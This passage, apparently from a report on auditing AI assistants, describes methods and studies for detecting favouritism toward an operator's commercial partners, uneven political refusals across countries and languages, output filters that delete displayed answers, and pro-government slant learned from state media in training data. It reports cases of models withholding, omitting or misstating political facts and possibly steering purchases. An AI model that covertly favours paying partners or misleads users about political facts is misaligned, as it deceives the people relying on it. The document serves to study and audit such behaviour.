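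Chu and Hou found a much larger effect when the products were otherwise identical. The models they tested chose among ten skincare products with the same price, rating, reviews and description, only one of which carried a real brand. The models picked the real brand in all 670 trials. But Chu and Hou estimated that an unknown brand would win half the time if its rating were just 0.075 stars higher or its price 7.3% lower, so the models seem to use a familiar name mainly as a tiebreaker.

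Parikh traced part of this preference to training. He used three open models whose developers had released a copy after each training stage, and compared the market leader in each category with the brand that most models recommend. For running shoes, the market leader is Nike and most models recommend Brooks. The recommended brand's share rose by 11 to 24 percentage points at the stage where a model learns which of two answers is better. Yet the training data for that stage contained almost no brand advice. For one of the models, a search of 260,000 pairs of answers found only three in which the preferred answer named the recommended brand.

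Parikh suspects that the models got their brand preferences from the other models that had judged the answers. The evidence is limited to the one case he could test, in which training moved the model's choices 8 points towards the brands that the judge model, GPT-4o, recommends. If he is right, a developer could produce an assistant that favours particular companies without training it on them.

### A brand-swap audit of an operator's partners

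An auditor can test whether an assistant favours its operator's partners, such as advertisers or companies whose checkout is built into the assistant. The auditor finds partners in public announcements and matches each with a non-partner that sells a similar product and is searched for by name about as often. Invented brands would be a poor control because models already favour real names over them, so almost any partner would seem to be unfairly favoured.

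In the payroll example, Brand A is a partner and Brand B is not. The auditor writes two descriptions with the same price and star rating, one stressing fast support and the other detailed reports. Each brand gets each description, and each comes first half the time:

| Version | Listed first | Listed second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Brand A, fast support | Brand B, detailed reports |
| 2 | Brand B, detailed reports | Brand A, fast support |
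| 3 | Brand B, fast support | Brand A, detailed reports |
| 4 | Brand A, detailed reports | Brand B, fast support |

An assistant that always prefers fast support will choose Brand A only in versions 1 and 2, and one that always takes the first option will choose Brand A only in versions 1 and 4. Both choose Brand A half the time, so a clear departure from 50% across many pairs must come from the names.

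An assistant's preference for its operator's commercial partners could still come from their popularity. Companies that can afford a partnership may also have more reviews and press coverage, and matching them with competitors of similar search volume won't remove all of that advantage. The auditor therefore runs the same test on rival assistants whose operators have no deal with these companies. If the preference comes from popularity, the rival assistants should show it too, because their models were trained on much the same text.

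Retrieval needs two further tests. In the first, the auditor asks ordinary shopping questions with search on and counts how often the partner ranks above its match. In the second, the auditor turns search off, pastes the same web pages into every assistant and asks the questions again. The table gives hypothetical results as the share of comparisons in which the partner ranks higher.

| Test | Operator's assistant | Rival assistants |
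|---|---|---|
| Swapped names, search off | 64% | 63% |
| Ordinary question, search on | 78% | 64% |
| Ordinary question, same pages for all | 65% | 64% |

The 64% result in the swapped-name test is not evidence of favouritism by the operator, because rival assistants produce the same result. Only the operator's assistant shows the 14-point gap with search on. The gap disappears when every assistant gets the same pages, so the likely cause is the pages that the operator's search supplies. The operator may rank partners higher on purpose, or its search engine may just index more of their pages.

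If the partner had still won 78% of the time with the same pages, retrieval could not have explained the gap. The auditor would have suspected the system prompt, the training or an edit to the word probabilities, which Camargo calls "probability placement" when it serves a commercial interest. The test with supplied pages cannot separate the effect of retrieval from that of a hidden instruction that applies only when search is on, because both effects would disappear.

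The auditor should score how the assistant presents each company as well as which one it recommends. As Camargo points out, an assistant can favour a company by describing it with words such as "reliable", or by mentioning only its competitors' drawbacks.

Distinguishing 78% from 64% takes about 160 independent comparisons per assistant, according to the sample-size formula given earlier. The operator may have fewer partners than that. Questions about the same partner belong in one cluster, so asking more questions per partner only partly makes up for having few partners.

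The auditor can also use the date of a deal to distinguish the effect of a partnership from that of a brand's popularity. If Brand A starts winning more often on the operator's assistant soon after the deal, but not on rival assistants, a general rise in its popularity is an unlikely explanation. The auditor has to collect answers before the deal, which means tracking many companies that may never become partners.

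An auditor could run an experiment with a willing advertiser, who would buy ChatGPT ads only in randomly chosen weeks while the auditor asked the same shopping questions every week. Over enough weeks, the advertiser's reputation and web coverage should be about the same with and without ads. If ChatGPT's unlabelled answers recommended the advertiser more often in the weeks with ads, that would be strong evidence against OpenAI's promise that ads do not influence answers. The experiment wouldn't cover long-term partnerships, which an outsider can't switch on and off.

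## Mapping what chatbots refuse to say about politics

An operator can influence what users learn by having its assistant decline certain requests, even if none of the assistant's answers are slanted. Auditors look for this with a refusal map, a table of how often an assistant declines requests, broken down by topic, country, language or product version. The map can show, for example, that an assistant writes protest flyers against one president but not another.

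### Building the map

The auditor needs a control to tell unequal treatment from general caution, as in a comparison of an app with its API. For example, an assistant that refuses 30% of requests about protests in China may refuse the same share of requests about protests elsewhere.

For *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote requests for help with lawful, non-violent political activity on 18 topics, then changed only the city names and the word for the government. One version named Beijing and Shanghai, another Washington and Atlanta, and a third the invented cities of Kingsport and Fairhaven, in case the models reacted to place names in general. Models developed in China refused substantially more often when the request concerned China. They also refused requests to organise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the request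 was for a peaceful rally supporting the government.

Comparisons between groups of models are much less reliable. Liu and colleagues estimated that the gap in refusal rates between four Chinese and four American models was 18.4 percentage points larger for political requests than for comparably harmful non-political ones. But 24% of the possible ways of dividing the eight models into two groups of four give a difference at least that large. Leaving out two of the American models, GPT-4o and Gemini, reduced the estimate to −0.9 points.

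Matched requests also show whether a model refuses one version of a question but answers the other. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a test of questions about international conflicts, found that GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.5-122B fully refused similar shares of prompts, 21.1% and 22.2%. But the share of one-sided refusals was 3.8% for GPT-OSS and 18.0% for Qwen.

The auditor then repeats the requests in other languages, from other countries and for different kinds of users. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B refused 29.7% of political requests that came with a short biography of a simulated user. Its refusal rate varied by 17 percentage points with the user's race and by 13 with the user's ideology.

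### Four ways of not answering

Auditors have to decide what counts as a refusal, and each kind of non-answer is easy to misclassify.

| Kind | What the user gets | How an auditor can get it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Outright refusal | An error, a stock message or "I can't help with that" | Counting an outage as a block, or ignorance as a refusal |
| Deflection | A reply that avoids the request, such as an offer to discuss something else | Counting it as an answer, or counting a reasonable caveat as evasion |
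| Deletion after display | An answer that appears and then vanishes | Saving only the final screen, or testing only the API |
| Omission | A fluent answer without the sensitive facts | Mistaking a short answer for a censored one |

Counting only outright refusals can make an assistant look more open in one language than it is. When Liu and colleagues repeated their test in Chinese, the Chinese models' non-answers shifted from refusals towards deflections.

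In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), Noels, Bied and colleagues tried to measure both refusals and omissions. They prompted 14 models, in up to six languages, with "Tell me about" followed by the name of one of 2,371 political figures, and analyzed 156,486 answers. About 3.3% were refusals, which they divided into errors, canned messages repeated word for word for different people, and refusals the model worded itself.

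The two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused most often in Russian and most often about people born in Russia. Noels and colleagues suggest that the models' developers may have tailored moderation to a domestic audience. DeepSeek and Qwen, both Chinese, also refused more about Chinese figures than about others, but they refused most often in Arabic, as did the French model Mistral. Claude and GPT-4o refused most often in Chinese. The study tested models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which their developers have since replaced several times, so its results don't describe current products.

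Some of the "refusals" in this study were probably ignorance or confusion. Mistral, asked about a misspelled "Clara Petei", replied that it worked only from training data up to 2023. Gemini sensibly replied that two prominent people were called Michael Collins, but the judge model marked this as a refusal. Noels and colleagues argue that admitting ignorance could still be a form of censorship, since the model could have made something up instead, but this argument is weak because a model that lacks information about a person should say so.

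An auditor can check whether a model declined out of ignorance by asking it about the same person in another language, or by asking for an uncontroversial fact such as the person's birthplace. If the model gives a full biography in English but declines in Russian, ignorance is a less likely explanation, although models know more in some languages than in others. The auditor can also ask about equally obscure people with no political importance. If the model declines to describe them as often as it does political figures, politics probably isn't the reason.

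Omissions are harder to measure because someone has to decide what a complete answer would include. Noels and colleagues used agreement among the models as the standard. If at least 80% of the models that described a person mentioned the same kind of crime, for example, they counted a description without it as an omission. This works badly where models disagree. Enough models agreed on a crime-related point for only nine of the 57 political figures born in China. Most of the models were Western, so a Russian or Chinese model could also score badly for giving a different account rather than for hiding something. Three of the models that omitted most (Wenxiaoyan, YandexGPT and Claude) also wrote shorter answers.

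### The Oversight Board's ten countries

The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions on Facebook and Instagram, published its first evaluation of language models in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). In March 2026 its researchers put seven requests about leaders or institutions to ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Two requests were for critical material, in the form of a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. Three were for a yes-or-no opinion on whether the target had done a good job, deserved support, or gave people good reasons to protest. The last two were for an argument justifying violence against the target and a limerick depicting or endorsing it.

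The researchers made each request about ten jurisdictions and four targets in each: an office, a named person, an institution and the government as a whole. They repeated everything five times and got 13,524 responses, not counting technical failures. All the requests were in English and came from an internet address in Australia, where none of the ten jurisdictions' speech laws apply.

The Board classed a jurisdiction as restrictive if its laws punish criticism of the authorities and there was evidence that they are actively enforced. It used ratings from Freedom House, which scores countries on political freedom, as a guide to enforcement. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey met both criteria. The permissive group was Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US, which either have no such laws or rarely enforce them.

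| Type of request | Refused, permissive | Refused, restrictive |
|---|---|---|
| Critical material | 14% | 34% |
| Opinion | 41% | 41% |
| Violent content | 94% | 92% |

Only the difference for critical material was statistically significant. For any given model and target, the odds of a refusal were an estimated 8.6 times as high for a restrictive jurisdiction, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.75 to 27.1. The interval is wide partly because the thousands of responses cover only five jurisdictions of each kind.

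Automated classifiers sorted the responses and agreed with human reviewers on 97% of a test sample of 390. The counts are therefore reliable under the Board's definitions, but those definitions are debatable. For example, the Board recorded a refusal if a model gave balanced reasons for and against supporting the Japanese government and declined to choose, though many people would call that a good answer. The 41% therefore measures unwillingness to take sides more than unwillingness to discuss politics.

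Models differed enormously in how they handled requests for critical material:

| Model | Refused, permissive | Refused, restrictive |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The overall averages imply that the other two models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 mini, together refused more than 40% of the permissive requests and about two-thirds of the restrictive ones.

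Google probably has no company-wide rule against criticising these governments, since one of its two Gemini models in the table refused 30% of the restrictive requests and the other refused none. The developer's home country doesn't explain the pattern either, because the gap for Meta's Llama was slightly larger than for either DeepSeek model. Grok 4 Fast wasn't even-handed on everything. It refused 89% of the requests for violent content about restrictive jurisdictions and 61% of those about permissive ones.

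The models usually refused flyers more often than limericks. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all five flyers requested against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, but none against Xi Jinping, Saudi Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman or the King of Thailand. When it refused a flyer about Turkey's president, it wrote that its rule "applies to any political figure, regardless of country", but it did not apply such a rule to Trump or Charles.

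### Law, danger or something else

The Board says it cannot determine the cause, which could be biases in the training data, side effects of later training, deliberate restrictions, or a combination of these. Nicolas Suzor, the Board member who helped lead the research, writes in *An Export We Don't Want* that many of the effects could come from "inadequate due diligence rather than deliberate censorship".

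Taiwan's results give reason to doubt that speech laws fully explain the refusals. Taiwan strongly protects free speech but had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten jurisdictions, above one of the restrictive ones. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of the requests for critical material about Taiwan and 7.5% of those about the other permissive jurisdictions. (The Board's table of Taiwan results seems to mislabel some rows, because it lists refusals for Gemini 3 Flash, which had none according to the text, but the Claude figures are consistent.) International controversy, or any connection with China, may trigger the refusals.

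The flyer request also implied that the user was in the country concerned, because it began by stating that there was a protest there. A model trained to keep users safe might refuse to write a flyer for a protest in Thailand, where insulting the king is a crime, but write one for a protest in London. Using an Australian address doesn't solve this problem, because the prompt never mentioned Australia. The Board warns that people planning a demonstration in Brisbane against events in China might get less help, but its flyer prompt didn't test that case. An auditor could test it by adding a version of the prompt that sets the protest in Brisbane. If refusals then fell to the level seen for permissive countries, concern for the user's safety would be the likely explanation, but if they stayed high, the models would be protecting the target of the protest.

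The Board tested models through cloud APIs, turned off the cloud providers' content filters, and gave every model a system prompt telling it to follow the user's instructions exactly. Its results therefore don't describe what users of the consumer apps get. News coverage blurred this distinction. For example, *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026), an Associated Press report, presented Claude's refusals as the behaviour of "Anthropic's chatbot".

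Meta funds the Board through a trust that Meta does not control, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was one of the ten models. The Board says that Meta had no role in the research and that Llama received the same analysis as the others. Nothing in the results suggests favouritism, since Llama had one of the larger gaps.

The Associated Press asked several AI companies for comment and got no immediate replies. The companies have no obligation to act on the findings. The Oversight Board can issue formal recommendations only to Meta (The Next Web, *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech*, 2026). The Board urged the other companies to disclose how they respond to government requests that affect their models' answers.

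### Repeating the map every two weeks

Auditors have to repeat a test to find out when a model changed. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, built a public tracker called AI Watchman that runs the same test about every two weeks. It asks GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 topics. Using fixed text instead of open questions lets the auditor know exactly what the model withheld. But few users ask a chatbot to repeat a page, and a model may decline for reasons unrelated to the topic.

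In the data up to September 2025, GPT-5 refused 1.2% of the pages and GPT-4.1 refused 3.9%. On subjects that are heavily censored in China, DeepSeek refused about 31% of pages and GPT-5 refused 0.4%. GPT-4.1 gave the length of the text as the reason for about 70% of its refusals. It gave this reason for refusing the page on the persecution of Uyghurs in China, although it had repeated longer articles more than 380 times.

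The tracker also detected two changes that OpenAI had not announced. Between 18 August and 1 September, GPT-4.1's refusals on the topic of Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. At the start of September, GPT-5's refusals on abortion rose from zero to 20%, while Texas legislators were debating a bill on abortion pills. Each topic has only about ten pages, so these increases represent refusals on about four more pages for Israel and two more for abortion.

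Dai and colleagues followed up a similar rise on GPT-4.1 by running some of the pages 100 times each. The model explicitly refused the page "Abortion" 88 times and avoided the task in another way the remaining 12 times. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused the control page, "Skilled worker". But it also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although the tracker had recorded that page as one the model would repeat. One request per page every two weeks can flag a possible change, but auditors need repeated requests before they can say what changed. The date of the Texas bill is only a lead, because with 421 topics, some jump will usually coincide with something in the news.

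### Ranking companies by what their models will write

SpeechMap, a volunteer project, asks models to write contentious speech and classifies each response as complete, evasive or a denial. It has published 569,000 responses from 269 models, or about 2,100 per model. About 64% were complete, 28% were denials and 7% were evasive. It also ranks companies by an index that uses a six-month moving average and gives the most weight to their newest models.

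In one update, Mistral took first place from xAI. Grok 4.20 completed 98.2% of requests when it reasoned before answering but only 62.6% when it didn't, so a single model name can cover two very different patterns of refusal.

The same update replaced the judge model, GPT-4o, with xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, mainly to save money. The overall share of complete responses moved by only 0.14 points, and about 5% of individual verdicts changed. Most of the changes involved evasive answers, and about 35% of the responses classified as evasive under GPT-4o received a different verdict under Grok. Some models' scores moved more than the overall figure. Claude Haiku 4.5's share of complete responses fell from 27.1% to 20.8% on the same answers, and Anthropic's index fell from 42.9 to 39.3. Differences of a few points between companies therefore mean little. The new judge also comes from one of the ranked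 companies, which is awkward, but SpeechMap publishes its data, so others can rescore the answers.

Large changes are more informative. When xAI released Grok 4 Fast, it completed about 78% of requests, while xAI's models typically completed more than 90%. According to SpeechMap, xAI then changed the system prompt that it adds to requests and asked for a new test. The score rose to 94.1% with reasoning and 97.9% without. This is unusually good evidence about which layer caused the refusals, because xAI said what it had changed and SpeechMap measured the result. However, SpeechMap had to trust xAI that nothing else had changed.

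SpeechMap treats a fall in completed requests as a regression, but an auditor looking for steering needs to know which requests the model declines. A model may refuse half of all contentious requests while treating every party alike, or it may refuse only the 2% that criticise its operator's owner.

### The answers that remain

Refusal maps work well for finding unequal access and dating changes in it, but they don't measure slant in the answers a model gives. In the Board's own data, DeepSeek-V3 answered all 60 opinion requests about China's leaders and institutions, so a refusal map would show complete openness even though every answer was favourable to them. Wenxiaoyan, a Chinese model in the earlier study by Noels and colleagues, likewise refused few requests about Chinese figures but often left out points that most other models mentioned.

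A slant audit has the opposite weakness, since it can score only the answers it gets. *Cross-National Audit*, an online test of how models' answers about governments differ between languages, drops any prompt that a model refused in either language. GPT-5.5 refused 2.5% of the prompts and DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6%, so DeepSeek's slant score covers only about two-thirds of the test, and probably the less sensitive part. Keeping the refusals in doesn't solve the problem, because a refusal typically loses when a judge compares it with a real answer, as *Model Audit*, a companion test, notes. A refusal in one language can therefore look like a less favourable opinion in that language.

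Auditors can avoid both errors by reporting each topic's refusal rate alongside the slant of the remaining answers. They can then recalculate the slant using only the prompts that every model answered. If DeepSeek looks balanced on those prompts but refuses most of the others, the finding of balance applies only to the subjects it answers questions about.

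## Telling filters, instructions and training data apart

A refusal map can show that DeepSeek declines questions about Tiananmen Square, but not whether the cause is a filter, the system prompt or training. Answers alone can't establish the cause with certainty, though a well-designed test can make some explanations much less likely than others.

Chinese assistants are good subjects for such tests because the Chinese government publishes rules on what they may say. With assistants from other countries, auditors usually have to guess whether an operator had any reason to restrict a topic.

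### What the rules require

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China and ban, among other things, content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model through further training and report to the authorities. Services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) cites the internet regulator's count of 238 services that completed this registration in 2024.

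*Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), a Chinese national standard, sets requirements for each layer. Companies must filter all their training data and reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". At least 90% of the model's sampled output must be free of 31 listed risks. Companies must also check what users type, using keywords, classifiers or other means. The appendix recommends a list of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly.

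The 90% requirement applies to the model's output before any other processing. A model can therefore meet it and still produce some forbidden content, which gives companies a reason to add an output filter. But they can't block everything about China, because the appendix also calls for at least 500 test questions that a model should not refuse, including some about China's system, history and national heroes.

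The standard took effect in November 2025, after the audits described below. Its drafters, who included staff from Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, worked from guidance published in February 2024. The editors of the English translation doubt that the authorities can enforce the stricter parts.

These rules are only partial ground truth. They required companies to restrict political content, but the duty covers the data, the model and the filters at once. Pan and Xu quote the regulator's slightly more specific account of a 2025 enforcement campaign, in which BaiChuan tightened its data collection and two other companies improved their blocking of politically sensitive content. An auditor with saved answers from before the campaign could have measured what each change did.

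### Watching the traffic

In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) observed filters in five consumer products. Three experts on Chinese censorship helped them write 80 questions likely to trigger censorship, each in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. In March 2025, their software typed every version into each product's website five times, always in a new chat, for 6,000 chats in total.

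The researchers also decrypted and recorded the data passing between their own browser and the company's server. Chat websites send an answer in small pieces as the model writes it, along with status codes that the page doesn't display. By comparing this traffic with the screen, the researchers could tell when a block occurred:

- **Before anything else.** The server returned an error without searching or writing. Qwen's error message even named the stage as "input".
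- **Around the search.** DeepSeek, Kimi and Baidu sometimes sent the search results and then stopped before the first word of an answer. Baidu also sometimes stopped before sending any results.
- **During or after the answer.** The server sent some or all of an answer, and then the page hid or replaced it.

In one chat, the researchers asked Qwen "Who is the leader of China?" The server sent a complete answer naming Xi Jinping, but the page showed only a warning about inappropriate content. Neither training nor instructions had stopped the model from answering, so a separate filter must have hidden the answer.

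Sometimes the server instead sent a refusal as an ordinary, finished answer with no sign of a filter. The researchers attributed these refusals to the model and listed 57 of them, 36 from DeepSeek. They recorded 1,118 filter blocks from Baidu, Kimi and DeepSeek alone. DeepSeek's users can't tell a filter block from a refusal by the model, because the page shows no warning when a filter blocks a question.

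Repeating the questions also helped identify the source of a refusal. DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao blocked the same questions at the input stage in all five runs. Of 349 questions blocked at the output stage, only 29 were blocked there in every run. An input filter checks the same text each time, while an output filter checks a newly written answer. The models' own refusals also varied, appearing in three of five runs on average. A refusal that appears in only some runs is therefore unlikely to come from an input filter, but it could come from an output filter or the model.

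This method depends on what the server reveals. Doubao and Baidu sent no explicit error codes for many blocks, so the researchers had to infer those blocks from pop-up messages and missing text. A filter that checked the whole answer before the server sent any of it, and replaced it with a stock apology, would have looked like the model refusing. The 57 refusals use a few fixed wordings, which would fit a stock message.

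An auditor also can't use traffic to tell the effects of a system prompt from those of training, because both affect the answer before the server sends it. If the company has released the model's weights, the auditor can run the model without the company's prompt or filters. If the model still refuses, training is the likely cause.

### Five companies under the same law

The five services differed greatly in how much they blocked and where:

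| Service | Questions blocked at least once, of 240 | Most common stage |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 186 | Output (79% of blocks) |
| Kimi (Moonshot) | 117 | Output (53%) |
| DeepSeek | 88 | Output (62%) |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 62 | Input (74%) |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 14 | Input (89%) |

(One sentence in the paper calls 143 of DeepSeek's blocks input blocks, but 143 is 62% of DeepSeek's total, the share that the paper gives elsewhere for output.)

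The law alone can't explain why Baidu blocked 13 times as many questions as Doubao. Doubao may be more permissive, or its model may write fewer answers that would trigger a filter. Ablove and colleagues didn't systematically score the answers that got through, so Doubao's lower number of blocked questions doesn't show that its users get fuller information.

A count of blocks can miss answers like one Qwen gave when asked in Chinese why the foreign minister Qin Gang was dismissed. In one of five runs, Qwen replied that he had not been dismissed and that his departure was a normal rotation of officials. In the other four, it cited reports of an extramarital affair. A filter that only blocks text could not have written the first answer, so it must have come from the model, its instructions or, because search was on, the pages it had retrieved.

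Search may also have triggered some of the blocks. DeepSeek answered 22% of questions when it completed a search and 88% when it skipped one. But DeepSeek's software decides when to search, so the questions that led to a search may already have been more sensitive.

The researchers found similar patterns of blocking when they tested from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. The *Interim Measures* apply to services for the public in mainland China, so they don't obviously require a company to block a user in Taiwan. A company might still do so because running one filter everywhere is simpler. The paper reports no tests from mainland China, where the blocking might differ.

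### Comparing origin with language

Pan and Xu compared models developed in China with models developed in the United States. Their 145 questions, most beginning "Please tell me about", came from three sources: events that Chinese censors had removed from social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. They asked nine models the questions through APIs, in up to 100 conversations per model, and randomised the order each time. The table gives refusal rates for questions in Chinese.

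| Model | Origin | Tested | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | China | 2023 | 60% |
| DeepSeek | China | 2025 | 36% |
| Ernie Bot (Baidu) | China | 2023 | 32% |
| ChatGLM | China | 2023 | 10% |
| Llama 2, uncensored version | US | 2023 | 2.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | US | 2023 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | US | 2025 | 0% |

The other two American models, Llama 2 and GPT-4, fell between 0% and 2.8%.

Chinese models might refuse more because decades of censorship have removed material from their Chinese training text. To test this, Pan and Xu asked every model except Ernie Bot the same questions in English. If censored Chinese text were the whole explanation, American models should also refuse often in Chinese, and Chinese models should refuse much less in English.

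Pan and Xu found that models refused more questions in Chinese than in English, but this gap was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. As a hypothetical example, suppose a Chinese model refuses 40% of questions in Chinese and 32% in English, while an American model refuses 2% and 1%. The gap between languages is 8 points for the Chinese model and 1 point for the American one, while the gap between models is 38 points in Chinese and 31 in English. Pan and Xu conclude that training data can't account for the whole difference between Chinese and American models.

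That conclusion is probably right for refusals, since ordinary web text seldom teaches a model to apologise and decline. But the language comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because what a model learns in one language can affect its answers in another. It also can't distinguish post-training from a system prompt or a filter, any of which could work in both languages. A model's origin doesn't isolate one layer either. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out that a developer's region affects its training data, the languages it supports and its moderation rules together. The Oversight Board's English-language tests also showed that country-related refusals occur in American models, not only Chinese ones.

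### The less sensitive questions

To test whether the Chinese models were just less capable or more cautious in general, Pan and Xu looked separately at 30 questions, out of the 145, that they judged less sensitive, such as those about Mao Zedong, the law against domestic violence and the novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. They checked that Baidu's censored search engine returned information on each. The Chinese models refused these questions much less often than the full set, and the gap with the American models shrank.

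This is good evidence against general caution. It is weaker evidence against gaps in the training data, because Chinese training text is plentiful on topics that Baidu allows people to read about. A model could do well on the 30 questions and badly on the rest just because it knows less about the rest. Equally obscure but non-political subjects would again be a useful control.

It is also hard to tell whether a wrong answer comes from ignorance or censorship. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. Pan and Xu treat completely inaccurate answers as a sign of censorship, but they acknowledge that a model with little information on a subject may make something up. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6–10% for the American models.

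Release dates are another clue. ChatGLM, which had by far the lowest refusal rate of the Chinese models, was the only one whose tested version came out before the *Interim Measures* took effect. Refusals by American models barely changed over the same period. But one early model isn't enough to show that the rules caused the increase, and ChatGLM's academic origins may also have made it less likely to refuse.

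The results for Chinese leaders suggest that DeepSeek's app adds a filter to whatever the model has learned. In Pan and Xu's API tests, the Chinese models, including DeepSeek, rarely refused questions about leaders and policies. Ablove and colleagues found that in the DeepSeek app, "Who is the leader of China?" produced an output block in at least four runs out of five in every language. The two teams may have tested different versions of DeepSeek, so this comparison is not conclusive.

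Pan and Xu also say their study doesn't establish that regulation caused the refusals. The refusal rates are also out of date, because seven of the nine models date from 2023 and developers have replaced all of them. The method will stay useful longer than the rates, and the researchers have published all 145 questions.

### State media in the training data

Censored text can also slant models whose developers never had to obey Chinese rules. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), published in Nature, traced how this could happen. The study focused on state-coordinated media, meaning news that the Chinese state scripts or selects for publication.

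The researchers first looked for state-coordinated media in CulturaX, a large public collection of web text for training models. By matching five-word sequences, they found 3.1 million Chinese-language documents that overlapped with such media, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of the collection. According to their own summary in Good Authority, *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* (2026), such text is about 41 times as common there as Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share was 24%.

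A developer couldn't remove most of this text by excluding official websites. Clark and Kiderra report in *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say by Shaping the Web* that only about 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news domains, and the rest had spread elsewhere on the web.

CulturaX is public, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the researchers gave commercial models the first half of distinctive phrases from state-coordinated media and checked whether the models completed them. They did so 3–10% of the time, at least as often as they completed phrases from general web text. A model is unlikely to reproduce a distinctive phrase that wasn't in its training data, so this is a rare case in which outsiders can learn about training data from answers alone. The test doesn't show that the phrases affected the models' opinions.

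To test for such an effect, the researchers needed a model they could train themselves. They chose Meta's Llama 2 13B partly because its original training data contained little or no Chinese state media, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*. After further training on 6,400 state-coordinated documents, the model gave a more pro-government answer than the original nearly 80% of the time when asked in Chinese, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the training had no effect. Training on other Chinese media or general Chinese web text had less effect, so the content of the documents mattered as well as their language.

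After training on 64,000 documents, the model answered no instead of yes when asked whether China is an autocracy. The researchers caution that text added at the end of training has more influence than the same text mixed in from the start. The experiment shows that state media can shift a model's answers, but it doesn't measure how much state media has shifted ChatGPT's.

The effect also carried over to other languages, most strongly to those with similar writing systems. This weakens Pan and Xu's argument, since Chinese training data could also affect a model's English answers.

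### The same model in two languages

Waight and colleagues then asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and in English. Because the developer and model stayed the same, a rule that applied equally in both languages couldn't produce a difference. Nine people compared pairs of answers without knowing which language each came from, and judged the Chinese one more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. On questions that weren't about China, their judgements were no different from chance, so the Chinese answers weren't simply more favourable in general. The rate ranged from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude Opus across the models tested.

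The pattern also appeared in 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their main language. The less free a country's press, the more models favoured its government when asked in that language instead of English. This is only a correlation, but it makes deliberate favouritism by the developers less likely, because an American company would have little reason to favour many governments, each only in its own language.

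Post-training could still contribute if the people or models that rated the Chinese example answers gave higher scores to a different tone than the raters of the English answers did. A hidden instruction for Chinese-speaking users is also possible, though nothing in the study suggests one.

The paper was in review for almost a year and a half, and by then the companies had retired most of the models it covered. The researchers repeated their analyses on newer models, including GPT-5.5, and report that the findings held.

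These results are consistent with Pan and Xu's. American models rarely refuse questions about China, but their answers can still be more favourable in Chinese. Training data is a good explanation for the difference in tone, while the much higher refusal rates of Chinese models probably come from post-training, instructions or filters.

In Good Authority, the researchers write that they have "no evidence that governments were deliberately trying" to influence the models' answers. Margaret Roberts, one of the study's authors, adds in Clark and Kiderra's article that the results are not evidence that AI companies set out to please those governments. The Chinese state intends to shape its own news, but the effect on American chatbots may be a by-product. The researchers expect governments to exploit this effect in future, if they aren't doing so already.

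### Safety or politics

A model may refuse a political request because it seems dangerous rather than because it is political. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these two reasons by removing the request and keeping only its subject. They built 3,600 politically sensitive prompts, half from posts that X had removed or withheld and half from a list of subjects sensitive in China, which they adapted to other countries. GPT-4o then extracted the topics of each prompt, and the researchers asked every model whether it could answer questions about those topics. They counted a refusal of this question as censorship, because it contained no harmful request.

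| Model | Refused the original prompt | Refused the topic alone |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.1% | 26.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 38.7% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o | 37.4% | 7.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 (Llama 70B version) | 25.8% | 11.8% |
| OLMo 7B | 21.0% | 2.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20.5% | 7.0% |

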